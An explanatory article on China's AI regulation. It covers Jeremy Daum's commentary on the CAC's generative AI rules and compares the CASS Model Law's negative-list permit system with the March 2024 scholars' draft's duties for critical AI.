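# Jeremy Daum and China Law Translate on draft Chinese comprehensive AI laws

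## Jeremy Daum, China Law Translate and China's existing AI rules

China has no single law on artificial intelligence. Since 2021 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has led the writing of separate sets of rules for the algorithms that pick what people see online, for deepfakes, and for chatbots and image generators. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would prepare a comprehensive AI law, meaning one national statute covering AI in general, and two groups of Chinese scholars have since published unofficial drafts. Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese legislation, has questioned whether AI should have a single law.

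Daum is a senior fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center. He mainly researches criminal procedure, especially the treatment of juveniles and mentally ill people. ChinaFile describes him as an authority on China's social credit system. He spent more than a decade in China working on joint legal reform projects. He founded China Law Translate, a collaborative site that publishes English translations of Chinese laws and regulations with commentary, and according to The Wire China he has been a contributing editor there for over ten years.

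China Law Translate has translated the government's AI rules. It published English versions of the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI and of the final text that July, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces with credit. It also translated the earlier rules on deepfakes. Other groups produced the English versions of the two drafts written by scholars. Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, organized the translation of the Model Law, the draft led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS). DigiChina, a Stanford project, published it as a guest piece, *Translation* (2023), without checking its accuracy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the English version of the March 2024 draft, Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's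 Republic of China*, which Etcetera Language Group translated and CSET's Ben Murphy edited.

### Where the AI rules rank

The AI rules issued so far belong to the lowest of three ranks of national legislation. Under the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only the Congress and its Standing Committee can make statutes. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below statutes, and the rules of ministries and agencies such as the CAC rank below those regulations. A text may not contradict one of higher rank.

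Ministry rules also have a narrower purpose, which is to carry out statutes or State Council regulations, decisions and orders. Unless one of those gives grounds for it, the rules may not add to people's obligations, reduce their rights or expand the ministry's own powers. Only a statute can create a crime. When a subject falls under the authority of several ministries, they either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

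A comprehensive AI law would therefore outrank all of the CAC's rules on AI, but it would not automatically override other statutes. If a new general provision in one law conflicts with an older special provision in another, and it is unclear which applies, the Standing Committee decides.

Long before that, a law usually appears in a legislative work plan, which lists the subjects officials intend to work on. An entry doesn't mean a bill exists. The Standing Committee adopts five-year and annual plans, and the State Council has its own annual plan, which must fit with them. The State Council listed an AI law in its 2023 plan, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* finds AI legislation in the national legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026, still without an official draft. Once a bill reaches the legislature, it normally goes through three readings, which take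 six to fourteen months in all, according to NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature.

Scholars write their drafts after a law is listed and before there is a bill. The Legislation Law lets lawmakers invite experts to help draft a technical law, or have a research institution draft it, so text from an academic draft could plausibly end up in the official one. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported in March 2024 that two or three scholars' drafts usually precede an important law. But these drafts have no official standing, and some have little or no effect on legislation. DigiChina's *Forum* on the Model Law describes how a government office asked a CASS team to draft a personal data law. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed work, the technology and the surrounding law had changed, and little of the 2005 text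 is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021.

### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The first of the three main sets of AI rules governs recommendation algorithms, though it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces it to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news and video apps let software decide what users saw. The CAC and three other bodies issued the final text on December 31, 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. By then its scope had widened. Platforms must manually adjust lists of trending topics and protect delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and they may not use algorithms for excessive price discrimination. Users can switch recommendations off.

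These rules also created the algorithm registry, which the later rules reuse. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilize people must tell the authorities how it trained and deployed the algorithm, including which datasets it used, and complete a security self-assessment. Part of the filing becomes public. Registering is a lighter duty than obtaining a permit, but it can be tedious. Some companies have made more than five filings for a single app.

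The next rules covered "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent promoted as a blander name for deepfakes. The CAC and two ministries issued them on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They apply to software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video online. Providers must register their algorithms, collect users' real names and label synthetic content that might mislead people.

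Daum discussed the deep synthesis rules in The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, an April 2023 episode of the podcast *Sinica*. He pointed out that the rules contain two labeling duties with different purposes. One is a visible notice for people who may not know that a machine made the picture. The other is a technical mark, possibly hidden in the file, that lets the authorities identify the tool that produced it. The rules forbid removing the marks, and Daum wondered who that ban would be enforced against, such as whether someone who reposts text that another person copied from a chatbot is liable for removing a tag they never saw.

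The deep synthesis rules took effect on January 10, 2023. On April 11 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text and images. Daum saw hardly any difference between the definitions of deep synthesis and generative AI, and was surprised that an update came so soon. Sheehan attributes the update to the CAC having written the earlier rules with faked video and audio in mind. The labels those rules required do little about a chatbot's false statements, and the rules covered only services offered over the internet.

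Daum saw the episode as part of a longer pattern. He thinks Bill Clinton was right to compare controlling the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall, a line people now quote as a famous misjudgment, because Chinese regulators keep adding rules as the technology changes. They wrote separate rules for livestreaming, comment sections, messaging apps, e-commerce and algorithms as each spread, and he sees the same concerns behind each set: content that could cause unrest, misinformation and, more recently, personal information and data security. He says regulators look nimble partly because they publish early and are "willing to walk some of it back". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium, the other guest, attributed the speed to one-party rule, which spares officials a new political fight over every revision.

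Daum called the draft generative AI rules "a band aid". He distinguished short-term fixes like these from China's long-term plans, such as pooling computing power across the country or building a regulated data market. He complained that foreign governments and media tend to treat the two as equal and focus on whatever is newest.

Sheehan agrees that the rules are narrow and that officials simply issue another when one falls short, but he argues that each round produces tools and experience for a later, general law. The registry is good evidence for that, since all three sets of rules rely on it. The two readings are compatible, because a patch can also be useful later, but they give different impressions of how much planning there was. Daum was speaking before the State Council put an AI law on its list, so his interview remarks are about the existing rules and can't be taken as a judgment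 of that plan.

### Daum on the draft generative AI rules

Daum identified five aims in the April draft: content control, preventing discrimination, protecting intellectual property, curbing misinformation, and protecting personal data. He said only the first takes a form peculiar to China, because Chinese censorship is so expansive. Other governments are also struggling with the remaining four. Asked how far the rules were about censorship, he said they were partly about it but were better seen as an attempt to extend China's whole existing body of data and content law to a new technology.

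Daum said that new Chinese laws in emerging fields are often aspirational and leave an industry space to grow, but that the state regulated speech long before the internet and the consequences in that area are real. The draft made companies that offer generative AI liable as producers of whatever their systems generate. He still expected AI-made content to keep spreading through Chinese social media. In his view, Chinese speech rules mostly target disturbances, so material circulates and the authorities act if it causes trouble. The threat of enforcement still deters people who are sharing things harmlessly.

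His sharpest criticism concerned training data, the material a model learns from. The draft, as translated for DigiChina by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Translation*, required providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of that data. Schaefer objected that nobody can promise this about text collected from the whole internet. Daum called the standard unworkable and thought it was also confused. A digital copy of a famous unicorn painting may reproduce the painting perfectly, but its content is false because unicorns don't exist, so it is unclear whether the copy counts as accurate data.

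Daum criticized the copyright duty for a different reason, calling its test circular. Training data could not contain content that infringes intellectual property rights, but a company must know what infringes to obey that rule, and the rule doesn't define it. Copyright protects some uses of a work and leaves others free, and courts and lawmakers have not yet settled whether training a model is one of the free uses. Daum suggested that the answer might depend on what the model produces and whether that competes with the original author's work.

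Daum asked whether a company would need consent from everyone whose personal data is in its training set, including a stranger in the background of a street photograph. The Personal Information Protection Law allows a photographer to photograph that stranger. This seems to me the weakest of the three complaints.

The draft already allowed grounds other than consent if statutes and regulations provided them, so the photograph might well have been lawful, but companies had to work out for themselves what was lawful.

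### What changed in July 2023

The CAC and six other national bodies issued the final rules on July 10, 2023, three months after the draft, and they took effect on August 15. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, link several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from research institutes tied to ministries. China Law Translate published a chart comparing the two versions. The main differences in the duties are these:

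| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take "effective measures" to make it more so |
| Copyright in training data | Data may contain nothing that infringes | Providers must not infringe others' rights |
| Personal data in training | Consent or another legal ground | Consent or another legal ground |
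| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Services that could sway opinion or mobilize people |
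| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |

The final rules most clearly softened the duty that Daum had called unworkable. Providers must make a real effort to achieve the result but no longer have to guarantee it. The rules also do not cover companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

The new wording does not resolve the copyright problem. It covers what the provider does instead of what the data contains, but it still forbids infringement without specifying whether training infringes. The March 2024 scholars' draft would settle this by allowing most such use. The final Article 7 also still requires providers to use data and underlying models "that have lawful sources", although the CAC removed the sentence making them responsible for the legality of their sources, as the Library of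 Congress' *China* (2023) reports.

Dropping the draft's real-name clause did not make chatbot users anonymous, because the deep synthesis rules have their own real-name requirement. Daum had compared such requirements to surveillance cameras, which nobody needs to watch all the time as long as there is a record to check when something goes wrong. The final text also added a power to block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

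Companies evidently found the resulting rules workable. Sun and Zeng note that by September 4, 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their algorithm filings and received approval to offer generative AI to the public. China has continued to revise its AI rules piecemeal since then. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, separate measures on labeling AI-generated content took effect on September 1, 2025. The deep synthesis rules had already imposed a labeling duty less than three years earlier.

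## The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences model law and its negative list

The Model Law would require a government permit for the AI systems that officials consider riskiest. Companies could launch all other systems without a permit and register them afterwards. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, leads the drafting team. The team published version 1.0 on August 15, 2023, the day the generative AI rules took effect, and has revised the text three times since.

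Zhou Hui defended the project in one of the short essays in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a Chinese collection on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible. He argues that China's existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can cover and what tools they give regulators. He says a statute could set general safety duties and deal separately with high-risk AI and with foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. He also wants the law to help the industry, and Chapter 2 of version 1.0 provides for public computing power, shared datasets and pilot projects in government offices.

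### What version 1.0 covers

Article 71 of DigiChina's English text, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), defines AI as automated systems that have some autonomy, serve particular goals and can influence a physical or virtual environment "through prediction, recommendation, or decision-making, etc." The definition includes the data, the model, the interface and any device that contains the system. It resembles the one in the European Union's AI Act. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped draft the Model Law, write in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that the international definition on which the EU's is based is widely accepted. Article 71 does not mention generating content, but the "etc." could cover it, and Article 35 requires labels on synthetic content.

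The law would apply to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in China. It would also cover activity abroad that affects, or may affect, China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its people and organizations (Article 2). Foreign developers and providers in that position would need a representative in China (Article 41).

A developer designs algorithms, labels data, or trains and tests models. A provider offers AI or technical support for it, either commercially or to the public for free. In the Chinese text, a developer does only research and development, so both a company that trains and sells a chatbot and a student who puts a free model online seem to count as providers.

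Article 14 would write China's speech controls into the statute by barring AI from generating content that incites subversion of the state, damages the national image or spreads "false and harmful information". Daum had identified content control as the only distinctively Chinese aim of the CAC's April 2023 draft, and the model law also includes it.

### How the negative list works

The National AI Office, a regulator that the Model Law would create, would lead the drafting of the negative list and update it periodically. Under Article 23, it would consider how important an AI product or service is to the economy and society. It would also consider how much national security, the public interest, economic order or people's rights would suffer if someone attacked, altered or destroyed the system, or illegally obtained or used it.

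That test doesn't mention systems that cause harm by malfunctioning, which is a strange gap in a list meant to cover dangerous AI. The office could presumably still list such a system because of its importance. The office must publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect, and promptly after each revision (Article 73).

Developers need a permit before they start research and development on a listed product, and providers need one before they offer it (Article 24). People who merely use it need none. Article 25 sets the conditions for a permit:

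- The applicant is a legal person established in China, and a Chinese citizen is in charge.
- It employs specialists in quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance.
- It has working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review.
- It has technical safeguards and an emergency plan suited to the risks.
- It has suitable premises, equipment and funding.

A foreign company would therefore need a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese head, and an individual researcher could not apply. Applicants must document that they meet these requirements and attach a security assessment of the AI and summaries of the logs from their technical safeguards (Article 26). The assessment and log summaries make sense for a finished product, but it is hard to see what a developer could put in them before the research has begun.

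The office does a preliminary check within ten working days and can ask for missing documents. Once it has accepted a complete application, it has 45 days to decide, and its head can grant ten more (Article 27). It must give written reasons for a refusal.

A permit covers a fixed period and a defined scope. The holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risk (Article 29). A company that updates its models several times a year could have to apply often. The office can suspend a permit after a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties, and can revoke it if the holder doesn't fix the problem or has another incident (Article 28).

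The provider of a system not on the negative list must register it within ten working days of launch. The provider submits contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm and a safety self-assessment (Article 44). If the documents are complete, the authority has 30 working days to issue a registration number, which the provider must display (Article 45).

The Model Law therefore has two tiers of control that differ mainly in timing. Officials review a listed system before anyone builds it and can refuse permission. They first learn of an unlisted system when people are already using it, and can then investigate and order changes. Zhou Hui argues in Yang and colleagues that this concentrates approval on the riskiest systems and spares other companies the cost. He prefers a list to a scale of risk grades because AI changes quickly, and vague grades would make planning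 harder and compliance more expensive for companies.

Companies off the list must still meet the law's general duties. The list does not ban what is on it, and Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in DigiChina's forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) that the draft has no list of prohibited applications.

### Duties of developers and providers

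Developers and providers share some duties for all AI systems. They must test each system for security before release, keep records that let them trace the cause of an accident, and fix any flaws they find (Articles 33 and 34). They must also carry out the safety assessments and ethics reviews that other national rules require.

Article 34 requires the developer to respond to a security incident at once and alert the provider. The provider must contain the problem, inform users and report to the authorities. It may choose not to inform users if its measures effectively protect them from harm, but the office can overrule that choice. The developer must then check whether the fault arose during development and, if it did, warn the other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem. The procedure resembles a product recall, and it makes sense because one company's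 model may run inside many other companies' apps.

A developer must guard against harmful bias when it labels data, designs the model and tests it (Article 37), and manage risk at each of those stages (Article 38). It must also share its risk records with providers and help them explain the system to users, as long as its trade secrets stay protected. For systems on the negative list, Article 42 also requires technical documentation, a quality management system and safety evaluations during development.

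Providers have more to do because they deal with the public:

- Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and explain its purpose and basic workings (Article 35).
- Explain how the system reached a decision, on request, when it has a large effect on someone's rights or interests (Article 36).
- Manage risks for as long as the product is in use, and keep the records for at least three years (Article 38).
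- Audit data, models and outputs at least every two years (Article 46).
- Give 30 working days' notice before closing a service, and delete users' personal information within 30 working days of closing it (Article 48).

A provider of a listed system must also make sure that a person can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs on its own (Article 50).

Qiheng Chen, another commentator in DigiChina's forum, thought this division of labor was a major improvement on the generative AI rules, which treat both companies that make models and companies that sell services built on those models as service providers. Under the Model Law, a developer could not use a contract or a claim of business secrecy to avoid helping the companies that build on its model.

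Article 43 places extra duties on developers of foundation models, whether or not their models are on the negative list. They must set fair rules for the companies that build on their models and cut off any that seriously violate the law. They may not abuse a dominant market position. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. Version 1.0 does not define "foundation model", so a developer could not tell from the text whether these duties applied to it.

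### The National AI Office and the penalties

The office would both promote and regulate AI, with local counterparts in provinces and large cities (Article 12). It would write rules, organize standard-setting, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations (Article 51). It could summon a company, demand an explanation, order an outside audit and suspend risky activity (Article 54). It would run a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme in which companies test products under reduced obligations (Article 56).

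Article 59 gives the office a separate power over foreigners. If people or organizations abroad use AI in ways that harm Chinese citizens or national security, the office can put them on "a Negative List" and restrict or ban their AI activities in China. The name is confusing because this list would cover offenders, while the negative list in Article 23 covers products and services.

For most violations, the office first orders a correction, issues a warning, confiscates illegal gains and halts the service. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum rises to 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible can face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan (Article 61). Working on a listed system without a permit can also bring a fine of 4 percent of revenue (Article 63).

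The clauses on penalties still need editing. Article 63 cites Article 32 for the permit requirement, but the requirement is in Article 24, and Article 32 lets people ask the office questions. The general penalty clause covers Articles 34 to 51, which leaves out, perhaps also by mistake, the Article 33 duty to test a system before release.

Someone harmed by an AI system could sue. If the developer or provider had not met its duties under the law, it would have to pay compensation unless it could prove it was not at fault (Article 66). Normally the person suing has to prove the other side's fault, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's model. Prosecutors and consumer groups could also sue when a violation harms many people (Article 67).

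Article 69 is much more lenient toward companies. A company that breaks the law escapes administrative punishment if an evaluation finds its compliance program effective, and in criminal cases prosecutors may decide not to charge it. The law's strictness in practice would depend heavily on who does those evaluations, which Article 69 doesn't specify.

### Criticism and later versions

DigiChina published its forum on August 23, 2023, eight days after version 1.0 appeared. Daum did not take part. The CASS team issued version 1.1 on September 7. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a short law firm notice, lists the draft's subjects as safety, the division of responsibilities and legal liability, and mentions that the team expected to revise it further.

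The larger changes came in version 2.0, on April 16, 2024. By then the drafters were from 20 academies and universities and one company, and they included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Version 3.0 followed on March 29, 2025, as Yang (2025) reported in *智能向善的新解法*.

Mingli Shi warned in the forum that a long or vague negative list could hold back the technology it was supposed to leave free of permits. The writer Johanna Costigan quoted the opposite argument there from Wang Jun, one of the drafters, that consumers' distrust limits the industry's growth and that clear duties "can significantly improve the business environment".

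Version 2.0 reduced the burden, but only for systems off the list. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) highlights its clear distinction between permits and registration. Version 1.0 had already separated the two in Article 23. What version 2.0 added, by Zhou Hui's account, was a minimum number of users below which a provider need not register:

| Activity | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
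|---|---|---|
| Developing a listed system | Permit | Permit |
| Offering a listed system | Permit | Permit |
| Offering an unlisted system with many users | Registration | Registration |
| Offering an unlisted system with few users | Registration | Neither |
| Only developing an unlisted system | Neither, by implication | Neither, explicitly |

Zhou Hui's essay gives no figure for the threshold. A laboratory working on a listed system would need a permit even if it never released anything.

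Shi and Jason Zhou, of Concordia AI, both found version 1.0 too vague about what goes on the negative list. Article 23 contains criteria, but they are broad enough to cover anything from a power grid's control software to a popular chatbot. Zhou Hui generally thinks that where a question isn't ready for an answer, the law should give a direction and leave room for later rules. That is reasonable for a fast-changing technology, but it weakens his claim that a list gives companies certainty. Until the office publishes the list, companies have no certainty and nobody can tell whether the Model Law is strict or lenient.

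Chen objected that version 1.0 treated open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, like commercial ones. Their developers may be researchers without the resources for ongoing compliance work, and their models put competitive pressure on dominant companies. The drafters answered this criticism most fully. Version 2.0 reduces or removes liability, under certain conditions, for people who offer free, open-source AI. It also proposes compliance guidance written for them and encourages the government to buy open-source products. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) presented open source as one of the two main additions.

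The second was intellectual property. Zhou Hui calls for fair use and statutory licensing, two ways to use copyrighted work without each owner's permission, so that developers can get enough training data. Version 3.0 recommends clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules*.

Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, also writing in Yang and colleagues, would go further and exclude free open-source AI from the law's scope, because its developers can't effectively control what others do with it.

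Dorwart expected companies to handle some of the Model Law's new duties, such as impact assessments and record-keeping, as part of the work they already do under the Personal Information Protection Law. He was more worried about how the two laws define roles. The Personal Information Protection Law has its own rules for dividing responsibility between a company and the contractors that process data for it, and those roles don't match the Model Law's developers and providers. Two companies signing a contract would have to work out who is liable under each law. He also foresaw overlapping filings and security assessments.

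Companies reported a similar problem. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote in 2024, in the same collection as Zhou Hui, that companies struggled to tell where the assessment of a large model ended and the ethics review began. Zhou Hui proposes easing personal data duties while a company develops a foundation model. This would remove some of the work but wouldn't reconcile the two sets of roles.

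**Liability.** Cheng also argued that lawmakers tend to put responsibility on the companies offering a service, which often have little control over the underlying model. Version 3.0 moved in the direction she wanted by adding a "safe harbor" for generative AI, which protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, write that it is intended particularly for cases where the cause of harm is uncertain. Under version 1.0, companies had to prove that they were not at fault, so this is a considerable shift in their favor.

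The same version adds protection for whistleblowers, rights for users, and tax incentives and other support for small companies. It would also require checks on whether new and existing rules suit the technology, though Daum observed that Chinese regulators already revise their AI rules often.

The drafters proposed a single regulator, the National AI Office, to keep several agencies from claiming authority over the same thing, a problem Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing water". Shi doubted that creating an office would be enough. The Personal Information Protection Law had put the CAC in charge of coordination, yet several other bodies still shared supervision of privacy. She thought the new office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that existing agencies would have to give up some of theirs.

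Version 1.0 largely meets the first condition, in Articles 51, 54 and 61. Version 2.0 adds a committee of ethics experts under the office to guide ethics reviews, which partly addresses Jason Zhou's complaint that the draft didn't explain how its controls related to the science ministry's reviews. There is much less on Shi's second condition. Zhou Hui's essay supports a single lead regulator but doesn't name any power that an existing agency would lose. Chen thought it would be impossible to draw the boundaries without first identifying which AI harms can't be handled by existing laws and regulators.

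## The March 2024 scholars' draft and its duties for critical AI

Seven scholars from seven institutions released the draft in Beijing on March 16, 2024. It gives all developers and providers basic duties and adds more for critical AI, a class of systems that officials would designate. It has no negative list and creates no general permit for AI. One of the lead authors, Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' AI advisory body, according to Global Times. Co-author Cheng Ying wanted to reduce service companies' liability, and co-author Han Xuzhi wanted the law to exclude free open-source AI. The draft includes both positions.

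### Why the drafters put development first

In Yang and colleagues, Zhang argues that China is ahead of most countries in AI but still catching up. She quotes a line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and concludes that the law should lighten companies' duties and tolerate some mistakes. Cheng gives more specific reasons: China lacks original theory, its supply chains are fragile, and the United States is holding it back. She thinks regulating all AI alike would slow China further.

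In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"), Zhang (2024) also favors a law of general principles that lawmakers fill in over time.

Eighteen of the draft's 96 articles promote AI. They provide for small companies' access to public computing power (Article 16), the opening of government data (Article 21) and tax credits for key projects (Article 29). Most of these clauses only commit the state to "support" or "encourage" something, with no budget or deadline. Article 16 goes further, since provincial authorities can hand a computing center to another operator if it runs into serious trouble.

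Cheng told Global Times that the EU regulates AI comprehensively and strictly, while the Chinese draft focuses on a limited class of systems. She also said that the EU's AI Act doesn't deal with the reasonable use of data, but this overstates the contrast. In her own essay two months later, she cites an EU provision that lets companies in a regulatory sandbox reuse personal data to train AI.

### What the draft covers

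Article 94 of Zhang and Yang defines AI as technology that uses computers "to simulate human intelligent behavior" for prediction, recommendation, decision-making, content generation and similar uses. Han explains that the drafters added the list of uses because simulating intelligent behavior would be too broad a test by itself, covering many ordinary automated systems. The list probably doesn't narrow the definition much, because a simple sales forecast is also a prediction and, unlike the Model Law, Article 94 doesn't require any autonomy.

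The exclusions in Article 95 limit the law more. It would not apply to personal or family use, scientific research, or free and open-source AI, and the military would make its own rules. Han wants university laboratories to be exempt from duties such as risk assessment, but he would regulate development once it is meant to produce something for others to use.

The open-source exclusion has no upper limit, so a company could apparently release a very powerful model for free and avoid every duty in the law, including those for critical AI. The draft also doesn't define "open source".

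### How officials would designate critical AI

Article 50 lists four kinds of critical AI:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure.
- AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity.
- Foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use.
- Anything else that statutes or State Council regulations add.

The draft gives no numerical thresholds for foundation models. Under Article 61, officials would grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it might cause, and would update the standards as the technology changes. This test includes harm from a malfunction, which the Model Law's negative-list criteria omit.

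The draft is less clear about who identifies critical AI. Article 62 assigns this to "the State", but the draft has no equivalent of the Model Law's National AI Office. Existing departments would each supervise AI in their own field (Article 59), under a national coordination mechanism (Article 58). A hospital's diagnostic model could interest both the health authorities and the CAC, and the draft doesn't settle which of them would designate it as critical.

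A provider must register within seven working days of receiving notice that its system is critical (Article 53), so regulators have to find the system first. Developers of general-purpose AI must submit safety assessments under Article 77, but no article requires other companies to report that they may have built a critical system. Regulators would have to rely on existing registries, complaints and their own investigations.

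After designation, developers and providers must:

- Build security measures alongside the system and keep them running with it (Article 51).
- Set up a security department and name a person responsible for protecting the AI (Article 52).
- Assess security risks at least once a year, fix the problems and report to the authorities (Article 54).
- Disclose risks to users and give them a workable way to supervise the system (Article 55).
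- Prepare an emergency plan and activate it at once after an incident (Article 56).
- Report mergers, divisions and closures (Article 57).

Developers must also write rules for labeling training data and audit the results. The authorities can inspect critical systems at random, order outside audits and run emergency drills with providers (Article 62).

### Duties that apply to ordinary AI

Before they offer any product, developers and providers must assess its security risks, including bias and the effect on people's rights (Article 42). They must repeat the assessment after a significant change and keep the report for three years. They may do the assessment themselves, and for ordinary systems they don't have to send the report to anyone.

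Developers must take "effective measures" to improve the accuracy and diversity of training data (Article 45). This repeats the softened wording of the July 2023 rules, which omits the guarantee that Daum had called unworkable. Providers must prevent prohibited content (Article 47) and put a hidden mark in their systems' output, plus a visible label where the output might mislead the public (Article 48). If a customer uses the service illegally, the provider must act against that customer and report it (Article 46).

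The scholars' draft would let people seriously affected by an AI decision demand an explanation, refuse a decision made entirely by AI, and have a human take part in a new one (Article 35). The Model Law's comparable article gives them only an explanation and a right to complain about it. The scholars' draft would also bar employers from punishing or dismissing a worker solely on the basis of an AI's decision (Article 37).

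Users have few duties beyond obeying the law. They may not use social media bots to manipulate product reviews, for example, and they must disclose when a work they want to protect is mainly AI-generated.

Chapter VI adds rules for nine uses, whether or not the system is critical. Officials, courts and doctors may treat an AI's decision only as a reference (Articles 69, 70 and 72). Biometric recognition needs a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, and under Article 74, other methods that would do the same job are preferred. A self-driving car in danger may not discriminate unreasonably between other people on the road (Article 75). Social credit scoring may not interfere with equal access to public services (Article 76).

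None of these articles bans an application outright. Yang Jianjun, another of the drafters, wrote with colleagues that lawmakers should prohibit certain biometric evaluations of people and prevent the use of AI for social scoring or for detecting emotions at work and school. The draft is much more permissive. Zheng Zhifeng, also a drafter, describes the chapter as guidance for later laws on each use.

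Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI to assess its safety regularly and to make it trustworthy through "value alignment", meaning training it to act in line with human values. Article 94 defines the Chinese term for general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields, so existing chatbots could plausibly qualify. The English text translates the term as "AGI", which usually suggests a future system as capable as a person.

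### Copyright and insurance

Article 24 lets developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use has a different purpose or function from the original, doesn't affect its normal use and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Cheng defends this with evidence from interviews and surveys. She reports that Chinese companies train mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and that domestic datasets rely heavily on government portals and news sites because copyright blocks the use of better material.

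The article settles the basic question that the 2023 rules left open, but not every dispute. A newspaper could still argue that a chatbot's summaries draw away its readers and so harm it unreasonably. Developers must also mark their sources conspicuously, but the draft doesn't explain where the marks would go, and it is hard to imagine how this would work for a model trained on billions of web pages.

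Article 36 keeps the ordinary tests of copyright and patent law for works made with AI and makes the extent of the user's contribution a factor. Only a person or a legal entity can own the rights, which go to the user unless the user and the provider have agreed otherwise.

The draft encourages AI companies to buy insurance without requiring it (Article 26). An insurer could inspect the insured company's AI and recommend improvements in writing. If the company neglected safety, the insurer could raise the premium or cancel the policy (Article 44). In the English translation, the company's duty is to maintain "the safety of insurance policyholders", but Yang Jianjun's Chinese summary has 保险标的, the thing insured, which makes more sense. An injured person could claim directly from the insurer and recover any shortfall from whoever caused the harm (Article 91).

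### Liability and penalties

A provider of ordinary AI must pay compensation if its product causes damage and it failed to meet its duties. A provider of critical AI must pay for damage unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). Users are liable for damage they cause through their own fault (Article 86). The Model Law's first version requires developers and providers of all AI to prove that they were not at fault.

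Article 87 protects AI services when a customer uses them to infringe someone's rights. Once the victim notifies the provider, it must warn the customer and take measures such as blocking prompts. A provider that reacts too slowly shares liability for the additional damage. It is also liable if it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing.

Under Article 90, a company that builds on someone else's foundation model and breaks the law is mainly liable. The model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and failed to act. Providers of open-source models do not share it at all. Victims can claim under product liability law when a product is defective (Article 88) and can seek punitive damages from someone who knowingly ignored a significant safety risk (Article 89).

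The fines match the Model Law's general ones, except that a serious violation can cost 5 percent of the previous year's turnover instead of 4 (Article 82). The authorities can also temporarily ban the managers responsible from senior posts. They may reduce or waive penalties for a company that has an effective compliance system, cooperates, and accepts punishment (Article 93).

### A chatbot and a hospital under both drafts

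Suppose a Chinese company trains a general-purpose model and offers it to the public as a paid chatbot. A hospital then adapts the model to help its doctors diagnose patients. The table applies the March 2024 draft and version 1.0 of the Model Law, as DigiChina published it, to this example.

| Question | Model Law 1.0 | March 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company need a permit? | Only if its product is on the negative list (Art. 24) | Only if another statute or a State Council regulation requires one (Art. 49) |
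| Does the hospital need a permit? | Only if diagnostic AI is on the list | It needs its usual medical licenses (Art. 72); the software follows the same rule as the chatbot |
| Who registers? | The provider of an unlisted product, after launch (Art. 44) | The provider of a critical system, after designation (Art. 53) |
| Who assesses risk? | Developers and providers, before release and during use (Arts. 33, 38, 39) | Developers and providers, before launch (Art. 42), and every year if the system is critical (Art. 54) |
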